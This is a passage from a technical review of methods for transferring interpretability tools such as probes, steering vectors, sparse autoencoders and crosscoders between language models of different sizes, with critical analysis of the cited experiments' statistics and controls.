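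Mapping back from the small model to the large one is harder, because P⁺P returns only the part of z that the small model kept. QP⁺ is therefore exact for every z only if the large model also discards everything the small one does. A larger model has room to keep more, and presumably does. So the premises don't imply an exact upward map, unless the directions that only the large model keeps never vary in practice.

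The argument can fail when features overlap, even if the small model keeps some information about every feature the large model represents. Suppose there are three universal features, and neither model represents the third. The small model stores the other two in one coordinate, which is 1 if the first feature is active, −1 if the second is, and 0 if neither is. The large model gives each its own axis, so it represents the same three cases as (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). All three premises hold, but no affine map from the small model to the large one is exact, because affine maps keep points on a line collinear and these three points are not collinear. If the cases are equally common, the best affine map explains 75% of the variance. A nonlinear map could recover both features exactly by applying ReLU to the coordinate and to its negative.

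Bello and colleagues used an SAE to turn Gemma 2 2B's activations into feature strengths, then fitted a linear map from those strengths to Gemma 2 9B's activations. In a steering test with three features, including capital letters and French, this map worked better than mapping the activations directly. The SAE's nonlinearity separates overlapping features before the map is applied, which an affine map cannot do by itself.

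The argument is stronger in the downward direction because QP⁺ becomes PQ⁺, which is exact if the small model keeps only things that the large one also keeps. Yenugula's R² of 0.844 from 1.4B to 410M is roughly what one would expect if that condition approximately held. The stitched losses point the same way. In all three families, downward stitches add less to the finishing model's loss than upward ones do, though the difference is tiny for GPT-2 (0.28 downward, 0.31 upward).

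Bello and colleagues' evidence for universal features is weaker than it looks. They took two SAE dictionaries of 16,384 features each, one for each Gemma model, and fitted a linear map from the 9B model's feature vectors to the 2B model's, row by row. The remaining error had a Frobenius norm of about 114, which they call small because it is spread over 38 million entries.

An error of 114 is about what chance would produce. SAE training commonly gives every feature vector a length of 1, and if these have that length, the whole dictionary has a norm of √16,384, or 128. The larger model's vectors have 3584 coordinates, so a least-squares fit to 16,384 unrelated rows would explain 3584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared norm, leaving an error of about 113. Bello and colleagues report much larger errors for random matrices of the same shape, but those errors depend on the size of the random entries.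 Entries with a variance of 1 would leave an error of about 5400 regardless of how good the real fit was.

A chance-level result doesn't count against universal features either. The fit pairs features by number, such as feature 7 of one SAE with feature 7 of the other, but separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily. The experiment therefore assumes a shared order that Premise 2 doesn't require. A fair test would first require matching the corresponding features. The SAEs also differ in relative depth, since both come from layer 20, which is about three quarters of the way through the 2B model but less than halfway through the 9B model.

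Equal feature strengths are the least plausible premise for models of different ability. If the 160M Pythia model detects something in a text that the 70M model does not, the feature is active in the larger model and absent in the smaller one. In Chen and colleagues' upward stitches, the 160M model's later layers reached a loss of 3.99. An exact map would have given their usual loss of 3.14, so at least one of the requirements for an exact map fails in practice.

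None of this refutes the hypothesis as Bello and colleagues state it, because they deliberately leave open how close "approximately" has to be. They suggest that a more formal version could bound the probability of an error above some threshold. Their main evidence is that steering vectors mapped from the small Gemma model still work in the large one, which a map can achieve without reproducing the whole activation.

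## Moving probes, steering vectors and dictionaries between sizes

A map between two models can have a high R² and still lose something important. A more direct test is to build a tool for one model, such as a probe or steering vector, use the map to transfer it to the other model, and check whether it still works.

The simplest tools use a single direction. For an activation x, a linear *probe* computes xw + c, where w is a column of weights and c is a constant, and outputs yes if the result is positive. Adding a *steering vector* v to the activations while the model generates text makes a behaviour more likely, such as replying in French. Researchers usually find v by averaging the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracting the average over examples that don't.

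### Reading uses one map and writing uses the other

Chen and colleagues' two stitches are up(x) = xP↑ + b↑ and down(y) = yP↓ + b↓. To use the small model's probe on the large model, we map the large model's activation y down and then apply the probe:

(yP↓ + b↓)w + c = y(P↓w) + (b↓w + c)

The right-hand side is another linear probe, with weights P↓w and constant b↓w + c, so it can run on the large model directly.

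A steering vector needs the upward map. Adding v to the small model's activation changes the mapped activation by

up(x + v) − up(x) = vP↑

The constant b↑ cancels, so Chen and colleagues use vP↑ alone. Bello and colleagues also add the map's constant to the vector. This gives every transferred vector the same extra component, unrelated to the behaviour. If that component is large, vectors for different behaviours will point in similar directions.

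The two maps can send the same direction to different places. Suppose the small model has one coordinate, and the large model has an exact copy of it and a second copy with a lot of unrelated noise added. The best downward map uses only the exact copy, so a probe becomes (1, 0). The best upward map predicts the same value for both copies, so a steering vector becomes (1, 1).

### Transferring a dictionary

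A sparse autoencoder both reads and writes, so it needs both maps. With activations as rows, its code is f = σ(xW_e + b_e), where σ is ReLU or a similar function, and its output is fW_d + b_d. To use it on the large model, one maps y down, applies the SAE, and maps the result back up. Multiplying this out gives a new SAE for the large model, without any training:

W_e′ = P↓W_e, b_e′ = b↓W_e + b_e

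W_d′ = W_dP↑, b_d′ = b_dP↑ + b↑

The rows of W_d′ are the feature directions in the large model. Each one is a weighted sum of the rows of P↑, and the number of rows in P↑ equals the small model's width. The rank of W_d′ therefore can't exceed that width, however many features the dictionary has. Gemma 2 2B and 9B have widths of 2304 and 3584, so the transferred SAE can't write to at least 1280 of the 9B model's dimensions. It also can't read from at least 1280 dimensions, because P↓ maps them to zero.

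The table compares each SAE, run on its own model, with its transferred version. "Added loss" is how much the prediction loss rises when the rebuilt activation replaces the real one. The last column is the large model's round-trip loss from the previous section, which doesn't involve an SAE.

| Models | Unexplained variance, own model | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, own model | Added loss, transferred | Added loss, maps only |
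|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Transferring the SAE doubles the unexplained variance in Gemma. Chen and colleagues suggest that the rank limit partly explains this, but the maps alone have the same limit and add much less loss. In Gemma, the loss from the maps and the SAE's usual loss add up to 0.80, close to the 0.85 observed. In Pythia they add up to 0.51, about a quarter of the observed 2.16, and in GPT-2 they add up to an eighth of the observed loss. Most of the loss in those two pairs must come from combining the SAE with the maps. The mapped activations may differ enough from the ones the SAE was trained on that it activates the wrong features.

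Chen and colleagues describe the transferred SAEs as better than random ones but certainly worse than SAEs trained on the large model. The table includes neither control.

The transferred SAE is more useful as a starting point for training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Pythia 160M, SAEs that started from transferred weights needed 30 to 50% less compute to explain around 90% of the variance than SAEs that started from random weights. This includes the compute for fitting the stitch, which is about 1% of that for a full SAE training run. The feature directions also moved less during training, so the transferred weights must have started closer to their final values.

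These savings assume that the small model's SAE already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that training it takes about two thirds as much compute as training the large model's SAE, so training a small SAE only to speed up a large one would use more compute than it saves. The advantage may also shrink in longer runs. In their rough fits for both Pythia and GPT-2, the error falls slightly faster with compute when training starts from random weights.

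### Transferring probes

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight yes-or-no classification datasets, using the same Pythia pair. For each dataset, they chose the k features (k between 1 and 50) in the 70M model's SAE whose average activation differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on them. They then applied the transferred features to the 160M model, either with the original probe or with one retrained on the 160M model's activations.

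The retrained probes were almost as accurate as probes on features from the 160M model's own SAE. Without retraining, the probes still beat random features on most datasets, but did poorly on those about code and language. Since retraining fixed those cases, the transferred features must have kept the relevant information, and the original probe was combining them wrongly. Probes trained on the whole activation transferred better. Without retraining, one from the 70M model was about as accurate as one trained on the 160M model.

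This is good evidence that the two models represent these properties in corresponding directions, but the practical benefit is small. All eight properties describe the text, so the 70M model and its own probe could classify the same text. A transferred probe is more valuable when the property describes the model being probed, such as whether its answer is wrong.

Sudakov and colleagues tested a probe of this kind on trivia questions. They trained a linear probe to detect wrong answers at each layer of one model, kept the best one, and applied it to another model's activations after mapping these into the first model's space. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen wrong answer higher than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing would give 0.5.

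When the probe came from the deeper model, learned layer matching (MATCHA) reached an average AUC of 0.693, compared with 0.664 for matching layers by relative depth. When it came from the shallower model, the two methods were almost equal, at 0.658 and 0.654. These averages include model pairs both within and across families. For a version of MATCHA that uses the same layer weights for every prompt, the individual results average about 0.72 over the 12 pairs within a family and 0.66 over the other 30. Probes therefore transfer somewhat better between sizes of one family, but still only moderately well. The main comparison has no score for a probe trained directly on the target model, so we can't tell how much accuracy is lost in transfer.

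### Steering the language of a reply

Chen and colleagues also moved steering vectors between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They made a vector for each of 20 European languages by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. As the model generated text, they fixed the activation's component along this vector at its usual value for the language, which they remeasured in the receiving model. They then counted how many replies to 163 prompts were in the target language, though none of the prompts asked for it.

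The table shows some of the results. Without steering, at most 1% of replies were in the target language.

| Language | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| French | 9% | 69% | 83% | 77% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% | 69% | 60% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% | 85% | 48% |
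| Czech | 55% | 0% | 42% | 2% |

The transferred vectors work almost as well as native ones for German and Spanish, but fail completely for Czech. Chen and colleagues found that transfer works better for languages that are more common in web text. They fitted the stitch on mostly English web text, so a direction that matters only for Czech would have had almost no influence on the stitch. Fitting it on more Czech text might help.

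Transferred vectors seem to beat the 9B model's own in French and Italian, apparently because of a fault in the tests of its own vectors. Steering the 9B model with its own vectors failed for nine languages, whose codes are consecutive in alphabetical order, from French (fr) to Romanian (ro). Steering the 2B model with its own vectors worked to some extent for all nine. The 9B model's French and Italian vectors also worked in the 2B model, so the vectors themselves were probably sound. Across the other 11 languages, the 9B model replied in the target language 54% of the time with its own vectors and 18% with transferred ones.

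Chen and colleagues ran no random-vector control. This matters little for the German result, since a random vector is very unlikely to make 83% of replies German. Vectors that steer the instruction-tuned Gemma models to follow formatting instructions transferred less well, especially from small models to large ones. Chen and colleagues computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, after special formatting tokens that they had left out when fitting the stitch.

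### Steering answers to multiple-choice questions

Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors from Gemma 2 2B to 9B for 13 sets of multiple-choice questions on traits such as openness and narcissism. For each question they measured the model's propensity, its score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer. They steered the 9B model with its own vector and with the transferred one, at a range of strengths, and compared the resulting propensities.

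At a given strength, the propensities correlated strongly across questions. The average correlation went from 0.73 for preferring immediate rewards to 0.98 for believing that no humans are watching. The mean squared difference between the propensities ranged from 0.005 to 0.096.

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because both sets of propensities come from the same 9B model answering the same questions and would correlate perfectly if neither vector had any effect. Bello and colleagues did not test a random vector here, which would have shown how much of the correlation comes from the questions alone. The average change in propensity under each vector would be more informative, because it would show whether both vectors push the answers in the same direction and by how much.

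### From a 1.7B model to a 235B model

*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) covers the largest difference in size, moving a direction from Qwen3 1.7B to three larger Qwen3 models. The direction makes a model less likely to stop and check its work while reasoning. To find it, Vitenko trained a natural language autoencoder, in which one language model describes an activation and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

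Vitenko took 35 points in one solution where the 1.7B model was about to express doubt with a word such as "Wait", and edited the description of the activation at each point to predict that the model would carry on instead. Vitenko then rebuilt the activation from the original and edited descriptions and subtracted one from the other to get a difference vector for each point. The steering direction is the average of these vectors, scaled to length 1. Vitenko adds it at paragraph breaks, starting after the first 256 tokens.

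A ridge map, fitted on about 46,700 pairs of activations, transfers the direction to each larger model. The table shows the direction's effect on 400 mathematics problems. A negative saving means the model wrote more. The 30B and 235B models use only 3 billion and 22 billion parameters per token, respectively.

| Qwen3 model | Tokens saved, transferred direction | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Tokens saved, random direction through the same map | Tokens saved, native direction found another way |
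|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 31.9% | −0.1 | −6.6% | 26.7% |
| 30B | 30.2% | −0.6 | −7.2% | 25.9% |
| 235B | 35.1% | −0.8 | −3.5% (development problems) | not run |

In the 1.7B model itself, the direction saved 30.2%. The savings agree closely across sizes partly because Vitenko tuned the steering strength for each larger model. Among the strengths that met limits on lost accuracy and unfinished answers, Vitenko chose the one whose saving on development problems was closest to the small model's. But tuning the strength would not make a useless direction shorten the reasoning, and the random directions made it longer.

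The native direction in the last column is the difference between the average activations before ordinary paragraphs and before paragraphs that begin with "Wait". It doesn't use the autoencoder, so it differs from the transferred direction in both the method and the model it came from. Building this kind of direction in both models tests the map more fairly. In the 8B model, the direction transferred from the 1.7B model saved 22.0% and the native one saved 26.7%, so the transferred direction had about four fifths of the native effect.

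Steering also removes necessary checks. On 128 competition problems, accuracy fell by 7.0 points in the 1.7B model and by 3.2 to 5.6 points in the larger ones. The map doesn't cause the whole loss, because accuracy also fell in the 1.7B model, which uses the direction without a map. Few errors could show up on the 400 easier problems, where the larger models were already at least 97.8% accurate.

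### Why the reader transfers less well

Vitenko also tested whether the small model's autoencoder could describe activations from the 8B and 30B models. The test maps a large model's activation into the small model's space, turns it into text, reconstructs an activation from the text, and maps the result back to the large model's space. The score is the share of variance preserved, after scaling every activation to the same length. On the small model's own activations, the autoencoder scores 0.632.

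| Path | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's activation, through the maps and the text | 0.334 | 0.386 |
| 1.7B model's activation on the same input, through the text and then up | 0.318 | 0.374 |
| Large model's activation, through the maps only | 0.584 | 0.686 |
| As in the first row, with descriptions shuffled between inputs | −0.612 | −0.613 |

The shuffled control shows that the descriptions contain information about each input. But reading the large model's activation is hardly better than reading the 1.7B model's on the same text, so most of what the reader recovers was already in the small model's activation.

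Vitenko also tested whether the descriptions captured information specific to the larger model. At about 960 paragraph breaks, Vitenko compared how likely each model was to express doubt next with how strongly the description of its activation suggested doubt. The difference between the two descriptions correlated only weakly with the difference between the two models, at 0.09 to 0.19 for the 8B model and 0.07 to 0.12 for the 30B. Comparing the activations directly along the steering direction gave higher correlations, 0.38 for the 8B and 0.17 for the 30B, so the maps had preserved some information about the larger models that the descriptions missed. Vitenko trained no native reader for the larger models, so the 0.632 is only an indirect comparison. Vitenko also did not test the reader on the 235B model.

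Moving one direction is easier because an imperfect map does less harm. If the transferred direction has a cosine of 0.7 with the ideal one, making the added vector 1.43 times as long gives it the full component along the ideal direction, plus a perpendicular component of about the same size. If the perpendicular component has little effect on the model, as is often true of random vectors, this rescaling corrects most of the error.

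A reader can't be repaired this way because it has to interpret every activation it receives, including parts that the small model never represented, and the map's error differs for each activation. The transferred SAE has the same problem. Probes are an intermediate case, because a probe reads many activations but takes only one number from each, and retraining can correct how it combines the features.

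### Replacing a whole activation

The hardest test is to replace an activation in one model with a mapped activation from another and see whether the receiving model can use it. Chen and colleagues' stitched models pass to some extent within a family, since their predictions get worse but don't collapse. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) reports a similar test between models from different developers. It doesn't compare sizes within one family, but it shows that a closely matched activation can still be far from usable.

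A small nonlinear network mapped activations from the middle of one model to the middle of another. On 20 new questions, the mapped activation was closest to the target model's activation for the same question 45 to 50% of the time in three pairs of models, compared with 5% by chance. An untrained network of the same design scored 5 to 15%. In a fourth pair, whose target was the encoder of FLAN-T5, the trained network scored 5%.

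Cárdenas Piepereit then gave the target model in each of the three successful pairs only the prompt "Answer:", replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with one mapped from a question, and let the model write 25 tokens. The test was whether the activations for the new text were closest to those for the original question. The control repeated this procedure with an activation mapped from a different question.

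| Source and target | Matching question | Control question |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 0.5B to Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

Only the transfer to Phi-3-mini had a detectable effect, and even there the match was loose. An activation from "What is the square of 9?" led the model to write about the area of a triangle. The two transfers to Mistral failed, although the mapped activations had been matched to the right question 50% and 45% of the time. A correct match only requires the right activation to be the closest of 20, so the mapped activation can still contain errors large enough to disrupt the later layers.

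The evidence is weak for both the success and the failures. The success rests on seven of 30 trials, and the 30 trials aren't fully independent because they repeat ten questions three times each. The failures might come from the choice of layer or the compressed 4-bit version of Mistral, but Cárdenas Piepereit did not test either explanation.

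## Matching sparse features between sizes

To find out whether a larger model, analysed on its own, has the same features as a smaller one, researchers train a separate SAE on each model and look for pairs of features that respond to the same text. Moving a probe or steering vector shows only whether a direction from one model works in another. Bello and colleagues' test of universal features did not include this matching step.

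### How the matching works

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual procedure, which needs two models with the same tokenizer.

1. Train an SAE on one layer of each model, or take published ones.
2. Run both models on the same text and record how strongly every feature activates on every token.
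3. Correlate each feature in the first SAE with every feature in the second, across tokens, and keep the partner with the highest correlation.
4. Drop pairs with a correlation below 0.1, and pairs that share no keyword among their five most activating tokens. Also drop features that respond most strongly to punctuation, spaces or special tokens.
5. Drop pairs in which several features have the same partner.
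6. Put the decoder directions of the remaining features into two matrices, with matched features in the same row, and score how similar the matrices are.
7. Shuffle the pairing and score again, to get a baseline.

The matching relies on activations because the decoder directions can't be compared directly. Cosine similarity is undefined between directions from models of different widths, and even at equal widths the residual coordinates are largely arbitrary, so one would first need a common map, such as a stitch. This problem doesn't arise within a single model. Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same one-layer model and could pair their features by cosine similarity, which averaged 0.9.

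Step 6 uses two scores that can compare models with different coordinate systems. SVCCA keeps the directions along which each matrix varies most, then applies CCA to them and averages the correlations. RSA again correlates the two models' rankings of distances, but here the distances are between features instead of inputs.

Step 5 matters because many features share a partner. At layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, 8170 of 32,768 pairs pass the filter on tokens, but only 4796 (15% of the original pairs) remain after step 5 removes the many-to-one pairs. Some many-to-one pairs arise because every feature is given a best partner, even if it has no real counterpart. Others come from *feature splitting*, in which one SAE uses several features for a property that another represents with one. Suppose one SAE has a separate feature for each day of the week and the other has one feature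 for all seven. If the days are equally common and each feature is simply on or off, each narrow feature correlates with the broad one at about √(1/7), or 0.38. All seven pass the threshold and are matched to the same partner, so step 5 discards them all, even though both models represent the days of the week.

The share of matched features therefore depends on both the models and how finely each dictionary divides concepts into features. Lan and colleagues found no clear trend in their scores when they varied dictionary size, but they did not test for feature splitting.

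### Gemma 2 at 2B and 9B

Two papers apply this method to Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using published SAEs. Lan and colleagues matched SAEs with 16,384 features each on 22,500 tokens of web text. *Semantic Convergence* (Son, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) changes the one-to-one step by repeatedly picking the most correlated pair of unmatched features, so a feature whose closest match is taken can be paired with another.

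| | Lan and colleagues | Son and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers (2B, 9B) | 11, 21 | 14, 19 |
| SVCCA, matched | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| SVCCA, shuffled | 0.009 | 0.005 to 0.034 over all layer pairs |
| RSA, matched | 0.195 | 0.22 (highest of any layer pair) |
| Features kept | typically about 20% | not reported |

Both papers find the highest scores in the middle layers. Son and colleagues report SVCCA scores of 0.64 to 0.71 for neighbouring middle-layer pairs, about 0.35 for early layers and 0.37 for layer 39 of the 9B model. Allowing several features to share a partner lowers the peak only from 0.73 to 0.69.

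The scores show that matched features have related positions in the 2B and 9B models' spaces. An interpretability tool built on the 2B model would still need a map between those spaces to work on the 9B, so the scores don't support Son and colleagues' conclusion that one could deploy such tools unchanged.

### What the SVCCA scores compare

An SVCCA of 0.70 suggests that the matched features are arranged alike in general, but the shuffled baselines suggest a narrower conclusion. For a single direction from each of two unrelated models, the average size of the correlation over n features is about √(2/(πn)). Lan and colleagues also scored small groups of features related to one concept, and the baselines for these groups follow this formula closely. The table covers layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M.

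| Concept | Features | SVCCA, shuffled | √(2/πn) | SVCCA, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 228 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Calendar | 126 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| Nature | 46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Countries | 32 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| People and roles | 31 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Emotions | 24 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

With two directions per model, CCA could fit noise more easily, and the baseline for the 46 nature features would be about 0.17. The scores therefore seem to compare only one leading direction from each model.

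This would explain why SVCCA is sometimes erratic. Between layer 2 of Pythia 70M and layer 3 of Pythia 160M, the score is 0.03 with many-to-one pairs and 0.35 without them. Son and colleagues combined the features for countries and people in the two Gemma models and got a score of 0.03, below the shuffled score of 0.13. They suggest that the models rarely group these concepts together. But if only one direction counts, the score can also be this low because a different direction dominates in each model.

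The RSA score, which is based on the distances between all the matched features, is much lower, at about 0.2. It may understate the similarity, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. The distances between them are therefore nearly equal, and small errors can change their ranking. The RSA scores are still far above their baseline of 0.0004, so the two Gemma models share some of the arrangement of their features, though probably less than an SVCCA score of 0.70 suggests.

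### Does choosing the best pairs inflate the scores?

The selection isn't directly circular, because it uses activations while the scores use decoder directions. Frequently active features are also unlikely to pass the correlation cutoff of 0.1 by chance, since the highest of 16,384 chance correlations over 22,500 tokens would be only about 0.03. Rare features can pass it more easily. If two features each activate only once in the sample, on the same token, their correlation is 1 whatever they represent.

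The larger problem is that the scores cover only the features kept after filtering. A dictionary in which 20% of features have good partners and 80% have none could still score 0.70. The shuffled baseline doesn't correct for this, because it re-pairs the selected features and leaves out the rejected ones. It clearly shows that the pairing is better than random, but only for the selected features.

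The filters also affect the result. In the one-layer model, removing features for full stops and padding raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, whereas removing features for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. Lan and colleagues argue that punctuation features are badly matched because two features can both activate on an exclamation mark while tracking different things about the sentence before it. That is plausible, but they adopted the filter after noticing that these pairs lowered the scores. Choosing the filters on one pair of models and then reporting the result on another would be more convincing.

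Lan and colleagues' best control compares Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights, apart from the token embeddings, are random. Only about 1% of feature pairs passed the selection, and their scores were very low, so selection alone doesn't produce high similarity. The contrast with trained models is smaller than it looks, however, because the SAEs in this control were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with about 8 billion for the published Pythia SAEs. With such short training, only 2 to 4% of pairs passed even between trained models.

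### SAEs change from one training run to the next

A feature can also lack a partner because the SAEs differ, even if the models don't. Two SAEs trained on the same data from Llama 3 8B, with different random starting weights, share only about 30% of their features, according to Paulo and Belrose (2025), as cited in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026). Delisle and Tan count a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some direction in the other SAE is at least 0.7, and they find that 47 to 63% of features are shared in the five models they test.

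A 20% match rate between two sizes is therefore hard to interpret without the match rate for two SAEs of the same model. The percentages above don't provide it, because they were computed with cosine similarity rather than with correlation and filters. But Lan and colleagues applied their method to two SAEs of Pythia 70M that differed only in their starting weights. The average SVCCA at matching layers was 0.376, far below the 0.70 between Gemma 2B and 9B. These SAEs were again the ones with short training, so the quality of an SAE can affect the score more than a fourfold difference in model size does.

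Two SAEs can find the same information even when their individual features differ. According to Delisle and Tan, Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the subspaces spanned by features mostly recur between runs, even though individual features often don't. Two SAEs can thus divide the same subspace in different ways, and one-to-one matching counts the differences as missing features.

Very large activations cause an extreme case of this because they can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. Let p be a unit vector along that component and q any unit vector perpendicular to it. An SAE can reconstruct p exactly with one feature along p, or with two features, (p + q)/√2 and (p − q)/√2, whose q parts cancel. Since any q works, each training run can result in a different one.

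Delisle and Tan call the partly aligned features "tiles". Tiles make up only about 1% of a dictionary, but they look important because removing one disturbs the cancellation and damages the model's predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

The effect varies between families. In five models, including Pythia 160M, 1.4B and 6.9B, only 5 to 11% of the 50 most important features recur, compared with 87% in Gemma 2 2B and 92% in Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma comparisons above are therefore fairly safe from this problem, but a comparison of the most important features in two Pythia sizes would mostly reflect chance outcomes of SAE training.

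Two remedies work. The first is to penalise the total strength of the active features. In the example, the single feature needs a strength of 1, while the pair needs 1/√2 each, or 1.41 in total, so the penalty favours the single feature. In GPT-2 this raised the recurrence of the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%. The second is to remove the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the output, which raised recurrence in the affected models to between 73% and 99.5%. But across the whole dictionary, the sharing rate with the second remedy was still only between 44% and 68%, so most of the ordinary instability has some other cause.

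### Crosscoders

Training a single dictionary on both models avoids the need to match two unstable ones. A *crosscoder*, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes one sparse code f from both models' activations on the same input. Each model m has its own decoder directions Wᵢᵐ, which rebuild its activation as the sum of fᵢWᵢᵐ over all features i. The directions can have a different number of dimensions in each model, so the method works for models of different widths.

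The usual test of whether a feature is shared compares the norms, or lengths, of its two directions. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, use

Δᵢ = ½ [ (‖Wᵢᴬ‖ − ‖Wᵢᴮ‖) / max(‖Wᵢᴬ‖, ‖Wᵢᴮ‖) + 1 ]

A feature that only model A uses scores 1, one that only model B uses scores 0, and one with equal norms in both scores 0.5. A feature counts as shared if it scores between 0.3 and 0.7. For example, a feature with a norm of 1 in A and 0.8 in B scores 0.6, so it is shared.

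The norms show only that both decoders write something when the feature is active. Chaudhari and colleagues trained two five-layer models on code, scientific papers and stories. One was dense and the other was a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its MLPs on each token. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though the cosine between their two decoder directions was near zero. The researchers take this as a sign that the method overestimates how much the models share.

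The low cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because the models were trained separately and could represent the same property in different coordinates. But they don't show that the labels are right either. To address this, Chaudhari and colleagues forced a chosen subset of features to have the same direction in both models. Other features in the shared range still had low cosines, and some pointed in opposite directions.

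This remedy can't work between sizes because a direction with 1024 numbers can't equal one with 2048. The cosine test fails for the same reason. One could instead check whether each model, on its own, activates the same features on the same text. A standard crosscoder isn't designed for that because its feature activations depend on both models.

### One dictionary that each model can use alone

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) give each model its own encoder as well as its own decoder. They trained the system on educational web text with four models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma 3 families. Because the tokenizers differ, the researchers first cut the text into windows that end at a token boundary in all four models.

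For each window, every encoder scores all the features in the dictionary. Half of the time, the system rescales the four codes so that no model dominates, adds them and selects the highest-scoring features for all four models. The rest of the time, it selects features using only the code of one randomly chosen model, so that this model's encoder learns to work without the others. Each decoder then rebuilds its own model's activation from that model's code and from the codes of the other three.

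Working alone, the models keep 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieve (0.803 against 0.831). A crosscoder trained for comparison explains 0.574, although Gemma 3 pulls that average down. Ognev and colleagues then test whether the features are shared in three ways:

- **Selection.** When each model picks 128 features for the same token, an average of 59 are common to all four.
- **Strength.** The median correlation of a feature's strength between models is 0.785, which is 1.8 times as high as for separate SAEs matched afterwards.
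- **Meaning.** About 17% of features have a description that is clear for at least one model. Those descriptions have an average clarity of 0.85 across all four models, on a scale where the cutoff for "clear" was 0.9.

The training directly rewards the first two kinds of agreement, as Ognev and colleagues acknowledge, so these results show that a common dictionary is possible, but not that the models would have produced one independently. The meaning test depends less on the training but covers a minority of features. The models also differ more in how they use the features than in how they detect them, since scores for a feature's effect on the output correlate at only 0.48 between models. Splitting also persists, as the dictionary has two separate features for the word "United".

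In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) map the models' activations into a common space, then train the SAE there. Each model has one linear adapter into a 3072-dimensional space and another out of it, with small networks between them that all the models share. The adapters and shared networks are trained to reconstruct each activation, predict the other models' activations from it, and place it closer to the other models' activations for the same text than to those for different text. Kim and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B, SmolLM2 1.7B and Falcon3 3B, then froze the space and added OLMo-2 7B by fitting only its two adapters.

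The SAE has 32,768 features, 32 of them active at a time. To compare two models, Kim and colleagues divide the number of features active in both by the number active in either. This overlap is 0.59 to 0.61 for every pair, so two models share about 24 of their 32 active features. They also compare the inputs that activate a given feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap across 590 candidate features is 0.569, which means that nearly three quarters of the inputs are shared if the sets are equally large. The two examples they print, cardinal numbers and nationalities, are at the high end of the range, with overlaps of 0.85 and 0.82.

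Here too, much of the agreement comes from training. The adapters make activations for the same text more similar before they reach the SAE, and an SAE gives similar codes to similar inputs. Kim and colleagues also chose only models that a linear map could already match well to Llama 3.2 3B, which ruled out five candidates, including Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B.

Kim and colleagues mapped several sizes of one family, Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 14B, into their interface's frozen space. At least 99.9% of these models' activations could be matched to the right text in other models. Mapping the activations into the space and back preserved 97.8%, 73.1% and 59.1% of their variance, respectively. The last two figures are close to what width alone would predict. Kim and colleagues first rescale the activations so that all directions have roughly equal variance, after which a space of 3072 dimensions can hold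 at most 3072/4096, or 75%, of the 8B model's variance and 60% of the 14B's. A dictionary in this space can identify which text the larger model is processing but has no access to the part of its activation lost in the mapping.

### Which features carry over

Chen and colleagues studied which kinds of features keep their function when a stitch transfers them from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. They measured each feature's contribution to predicting the next token, which is its activation multiplied by how much its decoder direction favours the token that actually follows. They correlated this contribution across tokens between the original feature in the small model and the transferred one in the medium model. A high correlation means that the two features are active in similar places and affect the prediction in similar ways.

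Chen and colleagues sorted the features by having another language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but a different meaning. For example, a sentence about buying three kinds of fruit might become one about fostering three kinds of animal. A feature for the last comma in a list would be active in both versions, while a feature for food would be active only in the first. They call features that are active in every version *structural* and all the others *semantic*.

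Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic features had many of both the best and the worst correlations. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use their extra dimensions mainly to represent increasingly specific meanings, while handling basic language modelling in a similar way. The experiment can't test this directly because it uses only features from the small model, which leaves out any that only the medium model has.

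How often a feature is active could also explain part of the pattern. A feature that is active in every rewritten version probably occurs in a lot of text, so it has more influence on the stitch's squared error. A feature for a rare topic has little influence, as Czech did on the stitch that carried the language vectors. Comparing structural and semantic features that are active equally often would separate the two explanations.

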